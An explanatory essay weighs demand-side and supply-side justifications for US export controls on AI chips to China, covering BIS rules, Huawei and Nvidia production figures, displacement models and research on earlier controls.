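# Should US controls on AI chips for China be justified by demand or by supply?

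## The controls and the two ways of justifying them

Since October 2022 the United States has limited which AI chips companies may sell to China, and which machines and parts China may buy to make its own. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the calculations that train and run AI models. The limits are export controls, which require a company to get a licence before it ships a controlled item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

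Most people who argue about these controls want to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, but they disagree about what a ban on sales does. Some say it gives Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, the customers that American firms must turn away, while others say it keeps China short of computing power because Huawei cannot make enough chips to fill the gap. The US government has acted on both views. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of a powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, to Chinese buyers, and in November 2026 BIS moved to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips abroad.

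### What an AI chip is, and who makes it

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first built them to draw computer graphics, which requires many small calculations at once, and AI turned out to need the same thing. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the core of AI work is multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers), and that a GPU does many of those multiplications at the same time.

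Two figures describe a chip well enough for this debate. Total processing performance (TPP) measures its speed. It is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. US rules set their thresholds in TPP. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data reach the processor, and in the best chips it depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory beside the processor. Training a model needs speed above all, while running a finished model for its users, called inference, depends more on memory. Nvidia, the American company that dominates this market, used this difference when it designed the H20 for China in late 2023. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a research note of July 2025, describes the H20 as having its speed cut to fit under the US limits but enough memory performance to make it ideal for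 inference.

Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other firms. It prints a design many times on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies, which are packaged with memory to form finished chips. Foundries name each generation of their technology, or process node, in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser and more efficient chips. Huawei also used to design chips and have TSMC make them. In late 2018, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7-nanometre processors, and TSMC made the processors for both. Today Huawei relies on SMIC, China's leading foundry. Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts SMIC's limit at 7 nanometres, a node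 Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020.

A buyer can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 of its Ascend 910C chips to compete with Nvidia systems of 72. The relevant measure for a country is therefore the performance of each chip times the number of chips. McGuire calculated this for 2025 using 400,000 chips for Huawei, the high end of public estimates, and 4.5 million for Nvidia. By these figures, Huawei made about 9 percent as many chips as Nvidia. But Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful, so Huawei's share of computing power was below 3 percent. Doubling Huawei's output in the calculation raises its share to about 5 percent.

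The inputs are uncertain. The US government's estimate for 2025 was 200,000 chips, while Rhodium Group cites projections of 700,000 or more. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the dies came from SMIC and how many from TSMC, which illicitly made nearly three million for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. But all of these figures fall within McGuire's high case, so the gap remains despite the uncertainty.

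### What the United States restricts

The oldest China-wide limit on AI chips covers finished chips. The 2022 rules stopped sales of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, in October 2023 BIS replaced its test of how fast chips can exchange data with a test of performance density, which relates a chip's performance to its size. It also extended the controls to weaker chips. In January 2026 BIS loosened the controls by replacing its presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this change cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

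BIS also restricts the means of making chips. It bars foundries such as TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese firms, so the chips have to be made in China. Production there is limited by controls on chipmaking equipment and, since December 2024, on HBM. Any one of these can be the binding constraint, the shortage that currently sets how many chips a maker can sell. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because of a shortage of HBM.

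The newest restriction concerns computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A firm in Shenzhen that cannot buy an Nvidia chip can pay a data centre in Malaysia for time on one, without any chip entering China. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a note by the law firm WilmerHale, says BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover such a service. Under the rule of November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.

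The main dates:

- May 2019: BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List, its list of organisations that may receive controlled goods only under licence.
- September 2020: TSMC stops making chips for Huawei.
- 7 October 2022: BIS issues the first China-wide rules on AI chips and advanced chipmaking machines.
- 17 October 2023: BIS tightens both sets of rules.
- December 2024: BIS controls exports of HBM to China.
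- 13 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it says that it will not enforce the rule.
- 9 April 2025: a government letter to Nvidia restricts sales of the H20. On 14 July Nvidia announces that it has assurances of licences. Both dates are from Rhodium Group.
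- September 2025: China's government bans its firms from buying Nvidia products.
- 8 December 2025: Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The rule follows on 15 January 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).
- 16 November 2026: BIS releases the rule on rented computing power.
- 17 November 2026: Nvidia says that it no longer ships the H200 and its sister products to China. It gives no reason, The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports.

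### The demand-side argument

People who make the demand-side argument judge a control by whether it gives Chinese chipmakers customers, revenue and experience or takes them away. In the dispute over how to justify the controls, "denying China demand" means leaving Chinese chipmakers without buyers. If Alibaba can buy Nvidia chips, for example, Huawei loses the order. Someone who wants to deny China demand in this sense therefore usually wants to sell US chips to China. The phrase could also mean leaving Chinese buyers such as Alibaba without the Nvidia chips they want, as a ban does.

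The strongest version of the argument is that Chinese AI firms would rather buy from Nvidia, and a ban sends their money to Huawei, which spends it on the next generation of chips. The ban also leads their engineers to spend time on Huawei's software. Developers program Nvidia chips through CUDA, Nvidia's own software platform, and Huawei chips through a rival called CANN. Moving a project from one to the other is slow and costly, so a firm that has moved may never move back. On this view, it is better to sell China chips good enough that firms choose them over Huawei's, and to keep the best ones at home. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) proposes letting Nvidia and its American rival AMD sell highly capable chips, though not the most capable. Rhodium Group calls this a "sliding scale", because the permitted chip has to improve whenever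 Huawei's does, and contrasts it with the "freeze-in-place" policy of the Biden years.

The best evidence for the argument is that the Chinese government told its firms not to buy from Nvidia weeks after Washington reopened sales of the H20. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with corporations among its supporters, points this out. ITIF reasons that Beijing would hardly have replaced the American ban with its own if the American ban had been hurting China. McGuire reads the same act as a bargaining ploy to get better chips. His reading has become harder to hold, since Washington then offered a better chip and Beijing restricted imports of that one too, though it may still be holding out for something newer. The episode also counts against ITIF's proposed remedy,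 because an American sale cannot take a customer from Huawei if Beijing forbids the customer to buy.

Rhodium Group also objects to the incentives this would create. If the United States relaxes its limits each time Huawei improves, Beijing gains a second reason to support Huawei, because doing so would get China better American chips.

Nvidia was the argument's loudest supporter under Jensen Huang, who resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) says he had helped to win the reversal of 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim with the H20 was to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack". Officials seem to have reasoned similarly about the H200. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that they came to see managed sales as a way to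 slow China's push for chip independence. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, was still making the case in June 2026 in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*.

Several of these supporters also say that sales to China pay for American research. This claim is about Nvidia's income, and it could be true even if the sales did not harm Huawei.

### The supply-side argument

Supporters of the supply-side argument judge a control by how much computing power it keeps China from buying, renting or making. McGuire gives the fullest version. He argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so computing power is the one advantage left to protect. In his view, Huawei cannot replace the chips Nvidia withholds because manufacturing capacity limits its output. Huawei already sells all it can make, so a ban would bring it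 more customers but no more chips to sell them. Every American chip that reaches China therefore adds to China's total. He estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power in one year than it could otherwise make in a year until 2028 or 2029.

That figure rests on company roadmaps and on a sales volume that McGuire assumed, and actual trade fell far short of that volume. By November 2026, according to Financial Express, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. The shortfall doesn't affect his reasoning about what each chip adds, but it means the policy did less harm in practice.

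Others reach the same conclusion with a simpler argument. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) objects to the H200 sales because they give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, adds that the sales also hurt the US, because Chinese orders draw on a chip supply chain that is already constrained. The shortage weakens the commercial case for selling to China, since a company that can sell everything it makes loses little when one country may not buy.

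"Supply" also covers two things, the chips that reach China and China's capacity to make its own. Limits on finished chips affect the first, while limits on foundry services, chipmaking machines and memory affect the second. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, from July 2025, judged that the limits on chipmaking tools had significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking. A person can consistently favour selling chips and withholding machines, and Rhodium Group expected the Trump administration to do that. Nvidia has good reason to agree, since Huawei is a weaker competitor without good machines.

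Demand-side reasoning also applies to chipmaking machines. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* accepts that the machine controls have in the near term kept China from going beyond 7 nanometres, but argues that they are steering Chinese customers towards Chinese toolmakers. Anyone who supports selling the H200 to take sales from Huawei has to explain why the US should not also sell machines to take sales from Huawei's suppliers. The usual answer is a supply-side one: machines add to capacity for years, whereas a chip adds only its own computing power.

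### What would decide between them

Some invented numbers show where the arguments part. Suppose that Nvidia sells China chips with 100 units of computing power, and that Huawei chips worth 30 units go unsold as a result. Those unsold chips are the displacement. China ends the year 70 units better off. For the sale to slow China down, the lost orders must cost Huawei more than 70 units of output in later years, through missing revenue and experience, and computing power in those years must matter as much as it does now. If Huawei would have sold every chip it could make in any case, displacement is zero and China simply gains 100. A supply-side thinker could therefore support a sale, if displacement were large and lasting, and a demand-side thinker could lose interest in one that displaced nothing. When a sale displaces a Chinese chip is a question of fact, and it turns on a few things that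 one can look for:

- Unsold Huawei chips would favour the demand-side argument, and waiting lists the supply-side one. The two camps disagree here about the present as well as the future. McGuire says that China cannot make enough of Huawei's 910C to meet demand at home. ITIF said in December 2025 that China had a surplus of computing capacity, although the same article reports strong Chinese demand for the H200, and the two claims sit awkwardly together.
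- Extra revenue helps Huawei only if money can buy what it lacks. Where the shortage is of foreign machines or memory that no Chinese firm may import, more orders do not become more chips until Chinese suppliers can make substitutes.
- Chinese buyers have to be free to choose. Beijing can approve imports selectively or tie them to purchases of domestic chips, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes, and then it is Beijing that decides how many orders Huawei loses.
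- The timing of AI progress sets the price of waiting. The demand-side argument accepts more computing power in China now in return for a weaker Huawei later, and that trade looks worse the faster AI improves. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) defended the H200 sales in February on the ground that AI progress had levelled off. Progress since then has not borne that out, so this defence of the sales is weaker now than when it appeared.

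## When a sale to China takes business from a Chinese chipmaker

An American chip sold in China takes an order from Huawei only if Huawei could have filled that order. A small model makes this exact. Suppose that in one year Chinese buyers want D units of computing power, Chinese chipmakers can produce at most K units, and China imports M units. Suppose too that buyers prefer imported chips and turn to Chinese ones only for what remains, which is the assumption kindest to the demand-side argument. Chinese chipmakers then sell either everything they can make or whatever demand the imports leave, whichever is less:

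domestic sales = the smaller of K and (D − M)

As long as imports (M) are smaller than the gap between Chinese demand (D) and what Chinese makers can supply (K), they displace no sales by Chinese makers. Once imports fill that gap, each additional unit imported takes one unit of sales from a Chinese maker.

### One year

As an example with invented numbers, suppose Chinese buyers want 10 units of computing power and Chinese makers can produce at most 3. Under a complete ban on imports, the makers sell 3 units and China gains 3. If China imports 5, the makers still sell 3 and China gains 8. If China imports 9, buyers want only 1 more, so the makers sell 1 and China gains 10. Taking 2 units of sales from Chinese makers therefore requires 9 units of exports, and China ends the year with 7 more units than under a ban.

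The first 7 units of exports each add a unit to China's total without taking sales from Chinese makers. The last 2 add nothing to the total because each replaces a unit of Chinese chips. A medium-sized sale is therefore the worst choice for Washington on either argument, since exporting 7 units would give China all the computing power it wants while Huawei still sold every chip it could make. Exports can hurt Huawei only if the US is willing to sell China nearly everything it wants.

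Beijing would choose that middling sale. In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins (2025) saw signs that the Chinese government would make customers keep using Huawei's products and let foreign chips make up the shortfall in Chinese production. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) also thought that Beijing might push Huawei's chips first and admit more imports once Huawei had run out. If the government can enforce this, buyers' preferences no longer matter, and US chips displace no Chinese ones, however many the United States offers.

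Some American chips already reach Chinese users through smuggling or because Chinese firms rent time on them abroad. Phillips-Robins argues that a few hundred thousand legal H200s would largely replace these chips. Suppose, in the example, that China already gets 2 units this way. A legal sale of 2 units that replaces them leaves China's gain at 5 and Chinese makers' sales at 3. A small sale may therefore neither add to China's computing power, as one side fears, nor take business from Chinese chipmakers, as the other hopes.

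The model also treats all chips as alike. If buyers insist on American chips for training but would accept Huawei's for running finished models (inference), there are two markets, each with its own demand, capacity and imports. A chip such as the H20, which suits inference, could then take sales from Huawei while Chinese firms were still short of chips for training.

Estimates differ, but most put Chinese output of AI chips far below Chinese demand. Phillips-Robins notes that Chinese AI developers consistently name the chip shortage as their main constraint. While that remains true, imports displace few or no sales by Chinese chipmakers.

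### A second year

A one-year example can't test the demand-side argument, which is that lost sales now mean less capacity later, so this example lets Chinese makers expand. In one version, revenue limits their growth, and each unit they sell pays for one more unit of capacity the next year. In the other, the supply of machines limits their growth, and they can get enough machines for one more unit of capacity, however much they earn. The numbers are again invented.

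| Imports in year 1 | Chinese makers' sales in year 1 | Computing power China gains in year 1 | Capacity in year 2 if revenue sets growth | Capacity in year 2 if machines set growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

If revenue sets growth, exporting 9 units lowers Chinese capacity in year 2 from 6 to 4. Suppose that the United States then stops selling, and that Chinese buyers take everything Chinese makers produce. Over the first two years China gains 14 units, against 9 under a ban from the start. Capacity then doubles each year in both cases, reaching 12 and 24 under the ban but only 8 and 16 after the sale. By the end of year 4 China has gained 45 units under the ban and 38 after the sale, so the sale benefits the United States, but only from the fourth year. Exports of 5 units never bring that benefit, because they take no sales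 from Chinese makers, and China stays 5 units ahead of where a ban would leave it.

If the supply of chipmaking machines determines how fast Chinese capacity grows, capacity in year 2 is 4 units regardless of how much the United States sells. With exports of 9 units, China gets 14 units over the two years, compared with 7 under a ban, and loses no capacity later.

A real chipmaker needs both money and machines, and it grows only as fast as the scarcer one allows. A lost order slows it only if it would have spent the money on machines it could get. This makes it hard to combine chip exports with limits on chipmaking machines. Phillips-Robins suggests that luring away Huawei's customers would work best alongside tougher limits on those machines. In the example, though, once machines hold growth to one unit, taking orders has no further effect unless Chinese makers lose so many that they can't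 pay even for the machines they can get. For that to happen, the United States would have to export all 10 units.

### How a shortage can help a chipmaker that has sold out

Imports do not change how many chips a sold-out maker sells, but they may change the price it gets. Under a ban, the buyers who need chips most bid against one another for Huawei's 3 units. If China imports 5 units, many of those buyers already have what they need, and Huawei must charge less for the same 3. Imports can therefore cut a Chinese maker's profit from the first imported unit, before they displace any of its sales. This is the best reply for supporters of the demand-side argument while Chinese output cannot grow.

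ITIF's *Export Controls Shrink Global Markets US Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023) predicted that the controls would let Chinese firms gain scale, sell at lower prices and earn more to invest in the next generation. A chipmaker has to expand its output to lower prices through scale, so this forecast fails where a shortage of machines or memory prevents expansion. The forecast of higher prices still holds there.

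Chinese chip firms have been earning more. According to AI Productivity's *Chinese Chip Firms Post Record Revenue as US Export Curbs Fuel Self-Sufficiency*, Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, went from a loss of 452 million yuan in 2024 to a profit of 2.1 billion in 2025, while its revenue rose more than fivefold to 6.5 billion. SMIC's revenue rose 16 percent to a record $9.3 billion. The site attributes these gains to the American restrictions. But spending on AI was growing anyway, and in 2025 Beijing was also steering buyers towards Chinese chips, so the figures can't show how much of the rise the restrictions caused.

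A chipmaker that cannot buy more machines can still spend extra profit on getting more working dies from the ones it has. Adamson and colleagues cite estimates that only 5 to 20 percent of Huawei's AI dies work, compared with a likely 60 to 80 percent of Nvidia's. Raising Huawei's share from 12.5 to 25 percent would double its number of working dies without new machines. K is therefore less fixed than the example assumes when machines are the limit. But more working dies would not mean more finished chips if memory were the shortage, as SemiAnalysis expected for Huawei in 2026 in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

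A lost AI order may also cost the foundry less than it costs the chip designer. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) describes how SMIC has to divide its most advanced lines among Huawei's phone processors, Huawei's AI chips and the designs of smaller firms such as Biren and Moore Threads, which received only limited capacity. If Alibaba bought from Nvidia instead of Huawei, Huawei would lose the sale, but SMIC could keep the freed lines busy by offering them to a customer already waiting.

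A chipmaker with a queue of orders can ask buyers worried about their place to pay now for chips due next year, then expand with that money instead of borrowing. Buyers have less reason to agree if they can order from Nvidia. Prepayment brings revenue forward without adding to it, so it speeds up expansion only when the chipmaker is short of cash and can get chipmaking machines.

Chinese chipmakers can also get money from the state. The third phase of the state's main chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, is worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), according to American Affairs. A second state fund, which began in late 2025, is meant to mobilise up to 1 trillion yuan for advanced technologies, including chips, and to invest for fifteen to twenty years. To the extent that the state replaces the revenue Nvidia takes, a sale doesn't slow Chinese makers. The replacement is imperfect,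 though. The Big Fund has paid out slowly because corruption scandals made officials cautious, and a firm that needs cash this year may prefer sales revenue to waiting for state money. Chinese makers have also raised money on the stock market. Moore Threads and MetaX sold shares to the public in late 2025, and Biren did so in early 2026. Some investors presumably expected a home market without Nvidia, so American sales might make such money harder to raise.

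**Engineers' experience.** Chipmakers learn by making chips, because engineers find out why dies fail, fix the cause and waste less of the next batch. A maker that sells every chip it can make gets the same practice whether or not China imports chips, and loses practice only when imports displace its output. Imports can still change who its customers are. If China's best AI labs get Nvidia chips, Huawei's chips go to firms that push the hardware less hard and report fewer faults, and Huawei's software platform also improves more slowly. Huawei could therefore learn less from its customers even when imports displace none of its output, though none of the works discussed here measures how much less.

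**Fear of a future cut-off.** A Chinese firm that expects Washington to cut it off again has reason to buy some Chinese chips as insurance, even if Nvidia's are better and available. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* argues that export controls have already damaged Chinese firms' trust in American suppliers, and that these firms will buy from others too, no matter what the United States sells. Suppose buyers in the example reserve 2 of their 10 units for Chinese chips for this reason. The United States can then export at most 8 units, Chinese makers sell at least 2, and the largest possible displacement falls from 3 units to 1.

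American Affairs reports a similar effect in chip factories. Without the American controls, it says, Chinese factories would have stayed reluctant to rely on inferior Chinese machines, and the October 2022 rules gave Chinese toolmakers their opening. It expects that by 2028 every new Chinese factory will be able to run with half of its machines made in China. Culpium's *Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China*, a newsletter article written in Taipei, disagrees about the cause. It argues that China has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips over at least 25 years, so being refused American chips adds only a little to its drive. Both may be right. Beijing has long wanted self-sufficiency in chips, but a factory manager who could buy the best foreign machine had little reason to share that goal until 2022.

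This is a stronger argument against having imposed the controls than for selling now. A manager who has started buying Chinese chips will not stop when Washington reopens sales unless he believes sales will stay open. Washington's quick reversal over the H20 in 2025 gave him little reason to believe that.

### Whether American chips enlarge the Chinese market

American chips may help increase Chinese demand for chips, which the argument so far has treated as independent of US sales. Phillips-Robins describes the advantage in computing power as compounding, because more chips make better AI products, better products bring in more revenue, and the revenue pays for more research. Firms that grow this way also want more chips of every kind the next year.

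In the example, suppose demand in year 2 equals 10 units plus whatever computing power China gained in year 1. Demand is then 13 units after a ban, 18 after exports of 5, and 20 after exports of 9. If revenue sets the Chinese makers' growth, exports in year 2 must exceed 7 units after a ban, 12 after exports of 5, and 16 after exports of 9 before they displace any Chinese chips, so the threshold rises with exports in year 1.

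Sales of American chips to China can directly benefit Chinese chips. Just Security notes that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, trains its models on American chips and is adapting those models to run on Chinese ones. A developer with more American chips can train better models, and if those models attract users, they increase demand for the Chinese chips that run them. Culpium notes that Nvidia sells software that uses its chips to speed up the calculations behind printing circuits on silicon, so Chinese firms could use Nvidia's chips to help make replacements for them.

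Growth in China's AI industry helps Huawei only to a limited extent. Once a chipmaker has sold out, more orders help it only by raising prices, and McGuire expects China's chip shortage to worsen as demand outgrows what Huawei can make. The new customers may also prefer Nvidia because they started out using its chips. For Washington, the industry's growth is the main problem, and the orders it brings Huawei are a lesser one.

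### What economic models find

*Sabotage as Industrial Policy* (Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, 2024) studies the related question of when a country gains by making a rival's industry less productive. It uses "sabotage" for any measure with that purpose, with the American chip controls in mind. It starts from a textbook model of trade between two countries, Home and Foreign, in which labour is the only input and buyers get each product from whichever country makes it more cheaply.

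A small loss of productivity in Foreign raises prices but leaves Foreign the cheaper producer, so Home's consumers pay more and get nothing in return. A large loss moves production to Home. That raises wages there relative to wages in Foreign, and Home's workers can buy more imports. Against this gain stands the extra cost of making the product at Home. For a small group of products that takes a share ε of spending, the two are roughly:

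gain = ε / [(1 + θ)(1 − Φ)]

cost = ε × log(Home's unit cost / Foreign's unit cost)

Here θ measures how readily buyers switch between countries when prices change, and Φ is the share of Home's spending that goes to imports. Home does best by sabotaging products that it could make almost as cheaply itself.

In a fuller version of the model for semiconductors, buyers treat American and foreign chips as imperfect substitutes. The United States imports 57 percent of its chips, and the rest of the world imports 9 percent of its chips from the United States. With these figures, partial sabotage of the foreign industry lowers American real income, while comprehensive sabotage raises it. If buyers switch readily between countries, a small amount of help to the foreign industry would raise American income more than even large-scale sabotage.

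The model has little direct bearing on AI chips. It measures American income, and a government may accept a lower income for security. It covers a single period, leaves out learning, and assumes that Foreign does not retaliate. Firms can hire workers and expand at constant cost, so nothing in it corresponds to K. It also fits controls on chipmaking machines better than controls on finished chips, because a machine control lowers what the rival can produce. Its case against half-measures still applies. By its logic, a mild machine control that raises costs without stopping production would be the worst kind. A middling sale was also the worst kind in the displacement example, but for a different reason.

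Unlike the sabotage model, the model in Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026) assumes that firms do more research when they can sell to a larger market and that knowledge spreads through trade. They estimate it from data on trade and patent citations, and find that American export controls slow technological progress in both countries, because China receives much less foreign knowledge and American firms do less research. This supports the demand-side claim that lost sales reduce American research, but goes against the demand-side claim that the controls speed China up. By contrast, in a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises, controls that are too strict can accelerate the rival's own innovation, and controls that are too lax let the rival get round them.

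In these models, a country that loses access to foreign technology has more reason to invent its own but less to learn from. Theory alone doesn't determine which effect is stronger.

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) estimates who would gain the sales American firms would lose if chip trade between the United States and China ended suddenly and completely. American firms would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year, and mainland Chinese firms would pick up about $9 billion of that, or 12 percent. South Korean firms would gain $21 billion, and firms in the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain between $12 billion and $15 billion each. ITIF wants controls kept to a minimum, so it had no motive to make the Chinese share look small. But the estimate covers all chips. Few firms outside the United States and China could supply advanced AI chips, so Chinese makers might take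 a larger share of those sales if they had the capacity.

There is some evidence that buyers behave this way. Federal Reserve research cited by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found that Chinese firms respond to chip controls by turning to suppliers outside the United States, some of them Chinese. The same research estimated that affected American companies lost more than $150 billion in market value.

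### What Chinese firms did after earlier controls

The most detailed evidence on how Chinese firms respond to export controls comes from a 2007 rule. BIS began to require licences for 59 categories of products with both civilian and military uses if the exporter knew, or should have known, that the buyer would put them to military use in China. It had removed another 18 categories from the draft list after a review. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used customs, company and patent records from 2000 to 2013 to compare Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the removed ones.

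The rule cut the affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States by 89.5 percent and their imports of those goods from the whole world by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. The firms' research spending rose by 49.1 percent relative to the comparison group, and their patent applications rose by 41.3 percent. Patents rose in both controlled and uncontrolled technologies, which suggests that firms were redesigning their products as well as copying the missing parts. Private firms accounted for most of the response.

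The demand-side argument depends less on these importers than on their Chinese suppliers. In the AI chip dispute, Alibaba corresponds to the importers and Huawei to the suppliers. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that Chinese suppliers of the controlled products increased their related patent applications by 361 percent. This is the closest thing to direct support for the claim that a ban helps domestic rivals. But because the starting number was close to zero, the increase is only about 0.07 applications per supplier. The records of who supplied whom also begin only in 2014, so the researchers had to assume the same links existed in earlier years.

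Other results in the study are also reasons for caution. When the researchers matched each affected firm to a similar unaffected one, the patent results held up, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 percent and capital by 5.7 percent. The researchers leave open whether the extra patents led to lasting gains in technology or productivity. Their results show that Chinese firms tried harder, but not that K in the displacement model went up.

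They also point to the Napoleonic Wars, when a blockade protected French firms from British competition. The firms adopted mechanised cotton spinning, and the change outlasted the blockade. This is a fair example of a cut-off helping a domestic industry. But spinning machines were much easier to build than the machines in a modern chip factory, and the supply-side argument relies on those machines being hard to replace.

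Research on the Entity List gives less support to the demand-side argument. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones between 2015 and 2022, and found that listing did not increase a firm's research spending or the share of its resources that went to research. Differences between the policies may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. The 2007 rule covered certain products and left the firms that used them otherwise free to trade, whereas an Entity List entry can cut a firm off from many suppliers at once. Hayakawa and Yang also measured the effect on the sanctioned firms themselves. A rival that gained customers because a listed firm could no longer supply them would not count as sanctioned, even though the demand-side argument is about that kind of firm.

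## The 2021 proposal to withhold machines and sell chips, and the 2022 rules

The controls in those studies covered goods for military use or particular firms. In January 2021, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposed a broader control on China. The United States and its allies would refuse to sell it the machines for making advanced chips but would keep selling it the chips themselves. When BIS issued its first China-wide rules 21 months later, it restricted the machines, as Khan had proposed, but it also restricted advanced chips.

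### Selling chips to a country that cannot make them

Khan wanted China to keep relying on imported chips, and he wanted the most advanced factories to stay in the United States and allied countries, where the US government and American chip designers could count on them in a crisis.

Khan saw China's reliance on imports as useful because a supplier can refuse particular customers. If no Chinese factory could make advanced chips, the United States and its allies could sell to an online retailer and refuse a weapons laboratory, and the laboratory would have nowhere else to buy them. He wanted to prevent uses such as military AI, nuclear weapons design and mass surveillance. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's later hope of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology also relies on dependence, but of a kind the United States creates by selling, as developers get used to its products,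 whereas the dependence Khan described comes from China's lack of chipmaking machines.

To keep China dependent, he looked for chokepoints, meaning inputs that advanced chip factories need and that only the United States and its allies supply. The most important were lithography machines, which print circuits on a wafer with light. The Netherlands and Japan make the kinds needed for mass production at 28 nanometres and below. If the Dutch refused to join, the United States and Japan could restrict other machines, such as those that etch and inspect wafers. He thought restricting all of these machines would be safer, because China could spend billions replacing one kind but might give up if it had to replace every kind at once. He also proposed limits on materials and on the American software that adapts chip designs to a particular factory. He wanted licensing officers to presume denial,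 because they usually approved applications under case-by-case review.

The effect would depend on the process node at which the limits began. Khan compared four:

| Limits begin at | Cost of the chips China could still make, relative to 5 nm chips | Chinese machine purchases affected (2021 projection) | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Moderate at first, because China already had many such factories |
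| 28 nm | 13 times | $7.5 billion | Strong in at least the near term |
| 16 nm | 5 times | $1.1 billion | Strong in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm | less than 2 times | none | Strong in the long term, but perhaps too narrow to matter much |

Khan also had an economic reason for treating machines and chips differently, which partly answers why someone who would sell China H200s should not also sell it chipmaking machines. The world needs a certain number of chips wherever they are made. If China can't build a factory, he argued, another country will build it and buy the same machines, so the machine makers lose sales for only a few years. A chip designer barred from selling to China can't replace its lost sales this way, and Khan feared that broad limits on chips could irreparably harm the American industry.

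The argument about machines depends on China continuing to buy chips from abroad. If China is barred from buying them, machine makers recover their lost Chinese sales only if other customers want the capacity that foreign factories would have built to supply China. Other customers have wanted it during the AI boom, so the chip restrictions have cost machine makers less than Khan's reasoning would suggest.

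In the brief, Khan proposed denying chips to the Chinese state, including its military, to supercomputing centres, to organisations that violate human rights, and to firms that work with the military. Other buyers could have chips for peaceful commercial use, and he proposed no limit on the chips' power. He wanted exporters to report who bought the best AI chips and how many. Governments would act against buyers who used these chips for military purposes, or who developed AI so unsafely or unethically that others might feel pressed to do the same. He also wanted cloud companies to vet very large customers, because Chinese firms could otherwise rent access to chips they were not allowed to buy.

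Khan noted that private Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while Chinese state subsidies to the country's own chip industry were about $15 billion a year. He concluded that continued sales would help American and allied firms keep their lead. The same figures suggest a demand-side worry, since redirecting a tenth of that spending to Chinese chipmakers would bring them more money than the subsidies. Khan did not draw that conclusion, and he had less need to, because without the machines Chinese factories could not have turned the extra orders into advanced chips.

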